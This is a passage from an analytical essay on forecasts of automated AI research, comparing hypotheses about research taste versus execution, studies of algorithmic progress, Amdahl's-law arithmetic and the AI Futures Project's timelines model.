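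Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but not on an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. That explanation would fit the execution hypothesis, but the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change. On METR's benchmarks, models are similarly weaker on tasks that need judgement than on checkable ones.

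A laboratory could separate the hypotheses more directly by randomly assigning research teams to two groups with the same compute. Teams in the first group would use a model only to carry out their own ideas, while teams in the second could also use it to choose what to study. If the second group did no better, the model's judgement would be adding little. To test the effect of practice, the laboratory could give teams versions of one base model that had practised in either few or many kinds of environment.

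Both experiments would need to run long enough for a new research direction to produce results. A benchmark score alone would not reveal a new direction, so the laboratory would also have to record when a model proposed measuring something that nobody there had measured before. Wu objected that defining such measures is most of the work in AI research, and no published figure shows how much of that work models now do.

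## Forecasts of automated AI research and what they assume

Laboratories don't publish how much their models contribute to choosing research questions, so anyone who forecasts the automation of AI research has to make an assumption about this. Patel assumes that AI research requires little work on choosing questions. The best-known forecasting model represents that work with a number for research taste.

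### Patel's argument

In his November 2026 essay, Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. The results in mathematics did much to change his mind. He grants Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields, but replies that if AI lacks these abilities, it solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

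He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly value a hard problem for the theory that people develop while solving it, and they would rather have group theory than the answer to the unit distance problem. An AI laboratory values a change that makes training more efficient, even if nobody can explain it. So a system that works through thousands of narrow questions could be worth far more to a laboratory than to a mathematics department.

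Patel's main historical example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, but his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Language networks at the time usually read text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. Training was slow because a computer could not process a token until it had finished the ones before it. Details from early in a long text also tended to get lost.

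Attention addresses both problems by letting a network draw directly on any other token and weight each by its relevance. Researchers had added it to translation networks in 2014, and Patel writes that many had recognised these advantages before 2017. Residual connections, which make very deep networks trainable, were public by the end of 2015. The Google team removed the step-by-step part and kept attention. They could soon tell that this worked, because their network beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation by more than two points on the standard score.

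If Douglas is right, the transformer was a recombination of known parts that produced a quick, measurable improvement, which is the kind of discovery AI has been making in mathematics. However, this is much easier to see now than it would have been in 2015, when the same parts could be combined in many other ways, most of which would have failed. A developer could test the example by giving a model trained only on texts from before 2016 a budget for experiments and seeing whether it arrives at something like the transformer. The result would be easier to judge than those of the proposed tests on relativity, because a computer can score each design.

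### Who defines the measure

Cindy Wu objects that defining a measure is most of the work. People usually start with a vague goal, such as a more capable model, and have to turn it into something a system can optimise without gaming it. This takes data and environments as well as a formula, and a bad measure leads to difficult repairs later.

Patel replied that methods of learning are general, so a laboratory can develop them on a narrow measure and still benefit in many other areas. The transformer was designed to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Researchers first worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the method then proved useful in many other subjects. He also doesn't expect the first automated researchers to be good at everything. GPT-6 can't edit his videos, for instance,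 but he thinks a system mainly good at AI research could make as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Patel relies most on a measure of how well a model predicts text it has never seen. OpenAI recently published this figure for 13 of its models, using text from its own codebase. The figure is expressed as log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

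The acceleration doesn't establish that AI found better methods. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and when it succeeded, it could apply two years of human research all at once. This explanation fits the timing and seems at least as plausible as a sudden contribution from AI.

Prediction loss is also an incomplete measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A laboratory that tracked only prediction loss would have missed a major advance, though o3's advantage was obvious on existing tests of mathematics and programming. Wu is therefore right that no single measure is enough, but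 several crude measures together may be enough to recognise most improvements.

Her point about data and environments is harder to answer. Patel replies that training text has improved mostly through better filtering and the use of text written by models, and that machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other subjects. His evidence covers the text stage of training but not reinforcement learning, where someone has to decide what models should practise and how to score it, which is closer to question finding.

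### A few large ideas or many small ones

If AI progress came mostly from small, measurable improvements, a system that can only solve problems it is given should be able to produce more of that progress. Two studies have tried to break down past progress. Both estimate gains in compute efficiency, the factor by which a newer method reduces the computing needed to reach the same performance.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed the important innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

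The researchers found much of the missing gain by repeating the comparison with different amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the step-by-step network it replaced, grew with the size of the training run, while the advantage of many other innovations hardly changed. Extrapolating to larger runs, they estimated that they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. This estimate depends on the trend continuing far beyond the sizes they tested.

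For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the gains multiply, it is fairer to compare them in doublings. Text contributed about 3.6 and recipes about 1.9, so text accounts for roughly two thirds of the progress.

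Most of the improvement in training text came from collecting more of it and filtering it better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that automated researchers could find many such improvements by simple testing. They could filter a collection in several ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that gives the best model. This supports Patel's argument.

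However, the largest runs in the study used less than a millionth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think new designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they kept those runs stable and within memory limits, and that a comparison of small models can't capture this benefit.

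The two studies don't really conflict, because Patel and Han start in 2019, when the transformer was already standard. Together they suggest that one very large idea was followed by many smaller gains. If Douglas's history is right, even the large idea could have come from someone combining known parts.

But both studies measure improvements within a field, and they begin too late to show how much the field owes to its founding ideas. In a July 2026 interview, Ord gave Wiblin two examples of the rare creative ideas that progress might depend on: connectionism, the idea that intelligence can arise from networks of simple connected units, and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. Connectionism took decades to prove useful, and researchers already had the idea by 2012, when the period studied by Gundlach and colleagues begins.

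### The cost of a slow step

A simple formula shows how much depends on the ideas that AI can't supply. Suppose a share $a$ of research time goes into work that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{a + (1-a)/s}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time AI can't speed up | Rest goes 20 times as fast | Rest goes 200 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
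|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 2% | 14 | 40 | 50 |

If people still have to do a fifth of the work, making the rest ten times faster again hardly helps. Reducing their share from 20% to 2% more than triples the speed-up. Once AI is good at execution, forecasts therefore depend much more on the human share, $a$, than on the speed-up of the rest, $s$. The execution hypothesis implies that $a$ stays the same, while the variety hypothesis implies that it falls as models learn to find questions. Recombination is an intermediate case, in which a model could suggest known methods but people would still choose the goals.

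John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described much the same limit in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that a model may write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive, because the model's poor judgement in some areas and its inability to check some of its own work hold up research. He expects each new model to remove some of these weaknesses and reveal others.

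The table gives the speed of researchers' work, but a laboratory's progress also depends on compute. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and compute matter equally, the rate of finding better methods grows with the square root of labour. A 4.2-fold speed-up in labour doubles that rate, and a 14-fold speed-up multiplies it by 3.8. Even a doubling would be a historic change, so the execution hypothesis is compatible with quite dramatic forecasts. For example, a commenter on the LessWrong essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* guessed that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast.

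Nobody has published a good estimate of $a$. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks in AI research, similar to the US government's O*NET database of occupations. Laboratories could then sort their usage logs into categories such as writing the code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next. That would show much more clearly where researchers' time goes, but not how much of the time spent on ideas is necessary.

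### When cheap experiments can replace insight

In AI research, insight and execution can often substitute for each other, but the formula assumes they can't. Suppose a good researcher thinks for a month and produces an idea with a 50% chance of working, while a model produces ideas in seconds that work one time in 500. On average, the researcher needs two experiments per success and the model needs 500. If an experiment costs $100, each of the model's successes costs $50,000, which a large laboratory would willingly pay to save months of waiting. If an experiment costs $1 million, each of the model's successes costs $500 million, while the researcher's experiments cost only $2 million per success.

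If experiments require few enough resources, $a$ can fall towards zero even if the model's taste has not improved. The formula fails in this case because the thinking was necessary only while experiments required many resources. This is the best argument for Patel's view that skill at solving posed problems may be enough.

Noise makes the search harder but still feasible. If 1% of useless ideas pass the test by chance, then 500 ideas yield about five false successes along with the one real improvement. Retesting those six takes little extra work. A more serious problem is that small experiments may not predict the results of a large training run, which a laboratory can afford to attempt only a few times.

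Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Noise could easily hide a 10% gain in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the transformer was partly like this method, though it also did well enough at the small scale of 2017 for people to notice.

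Davidson concludes that methods whose benefits appear only at large scale make rapid progress from software alone less likely, but only slightly. Some of what looks like better software came from running it on more compute. But companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the result much. This seems a reasonable answer about the size of past gains, but it doesn't help an automated researcher recognise such a method when it lacks the compute for large runs.

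Experiments also can't make up for an idea that the model never generates. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, told Patel that the question for him is how far today's recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner a chip could run. Small changes may be enough if it is close, but if the best learner works quite differently, a system could test every variation on the current recipe and never find it.

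### Research taste in a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, publishes a detailed model of how AI research might become automated. The model's early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone depends little on research taste.

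*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a short calculation to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. As of August 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI made coding twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast. The calculation assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. After weighing other methods too, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

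Automating research as a whole also requires taste. The model multiplies research taste by the number of experiments a company can run to get its research effort $R$. Software efficiency $S$, meaning how much a company gets out of each unit of training compute, then grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Better software also makes the AI's own taste better. If taste doubles $m$ times for every doubling of $S$, and compute and the number of experiments stay fixed, the growth rate of $S$ is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. Progress therefore speeds up by itself if $m$ is above $\beta$ and slows down if it is below. With one set of parameters that Lifland chose, there was a 38% chance that taste alone would be enough for progress to keep speeding up.

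An example with invented numbers shows how a lower $m$ changes the dates. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.4 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months.

| Doublings of software efficiency | Taste improves quickly ($m = 0.5$) | Taste improves slowly ($m = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 months | 20 months |
| 12 | 34 months | 115 months |

Slower growth in taste delays the nearer goal by about half a year and the more distant one by nearly seven years. People who disagree about taste could therefore make similar forecasts for the next year or two and very different ones for superintelligence.

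In the model, a company's taste is the average over the researchers who remain once AI has replaced the weakest. But a few people often set the direction for everyone else, so their judgement probably counts for more than it would in an average. The model also leaves out how people and AI might improve each other's choices.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028.

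| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how automated Anthropic's research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, matched to recent progress | February 2027 |

The full model gives an earlier date than the straight line, partly because it counts further automation and partly because it usually starts from better taste. In its median run, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues don't separate the two effects, so it's unclear how many months of the difference come from taste.

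They also didn't measure that taste. They took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and kept only the simulated runs that agreed, which tend to be ones in which AI has good taste. But all three hypotheses can explain a faster pace, so this is weak evidence that AI has good taste. Before the assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, the most aggressive, had given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance. When a forecasting model performs this badly, its unlikely runs may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues consider several ways it may have been wrong, without reaching strong conclusions.

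The group had already brought its dates forward earlier in the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because models were completing longer programming tasks. The November revision came mostly from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Neither change was made mainly because of better evidence of AI finding questions.

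### What the forecasters disagree about

The best-known forecasts are for different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Sutskever gave his in the 2025 interview where he told the story of the two students.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
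| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil | The same | 10–20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | 5 to 20 years from November 2025 |

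Other forecasts fall near the early end. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government within a year if nobody slows down.

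Sutskever's forecast depends most directly on what practice can teach. He thinks models generalise much worse than people and that researchers need to find a better way for them to learn. If practice in enough environments produced broad transfer, his main reason for expecting a longer wait would disappear. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised a similar concern when Patel asked him for the most likely technical reason why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge said models might keep getting better at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment without ever generalising properly. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

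Ord's forecast depends largely on this question. He told Wiblin that if progress needs only small changes to current methods and attention to what works, there could be explosive growth, and he couldn't rule it out within nine months. If it needs rare ideas like connectionism, AI has yet to show it can produce them. He also has a reason for caution unrelated to research ability. A superintelligent system fresh from a data centre would resemble a brilliant graduate with no experience of any particular job, and gaining that experience might take between six months and 20 years. He gave this interview before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results and METR's assessment, so his median may have changed.

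Erdil said that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about how likely a software-only singularity is. In that scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed amount of compute and data, and each improvement speeds up the next for many rounds. Erdil could accept that models have excellent research taste and still expect progress to slow because experiments need more compute or the data run out. In the model's terms, the two may disagree about $\beta$ as much as about $m$.

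Erdil's predictions for 2027 also show that AI could do well on a measure of ability long before full automation. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots doing simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Patel suggested speed at mastering an unfamiliar game as a good measure of general progress, so the two might well agree next year that AI has done well on a similar measure, while Erdil's median for full automation would still be 13 years away.
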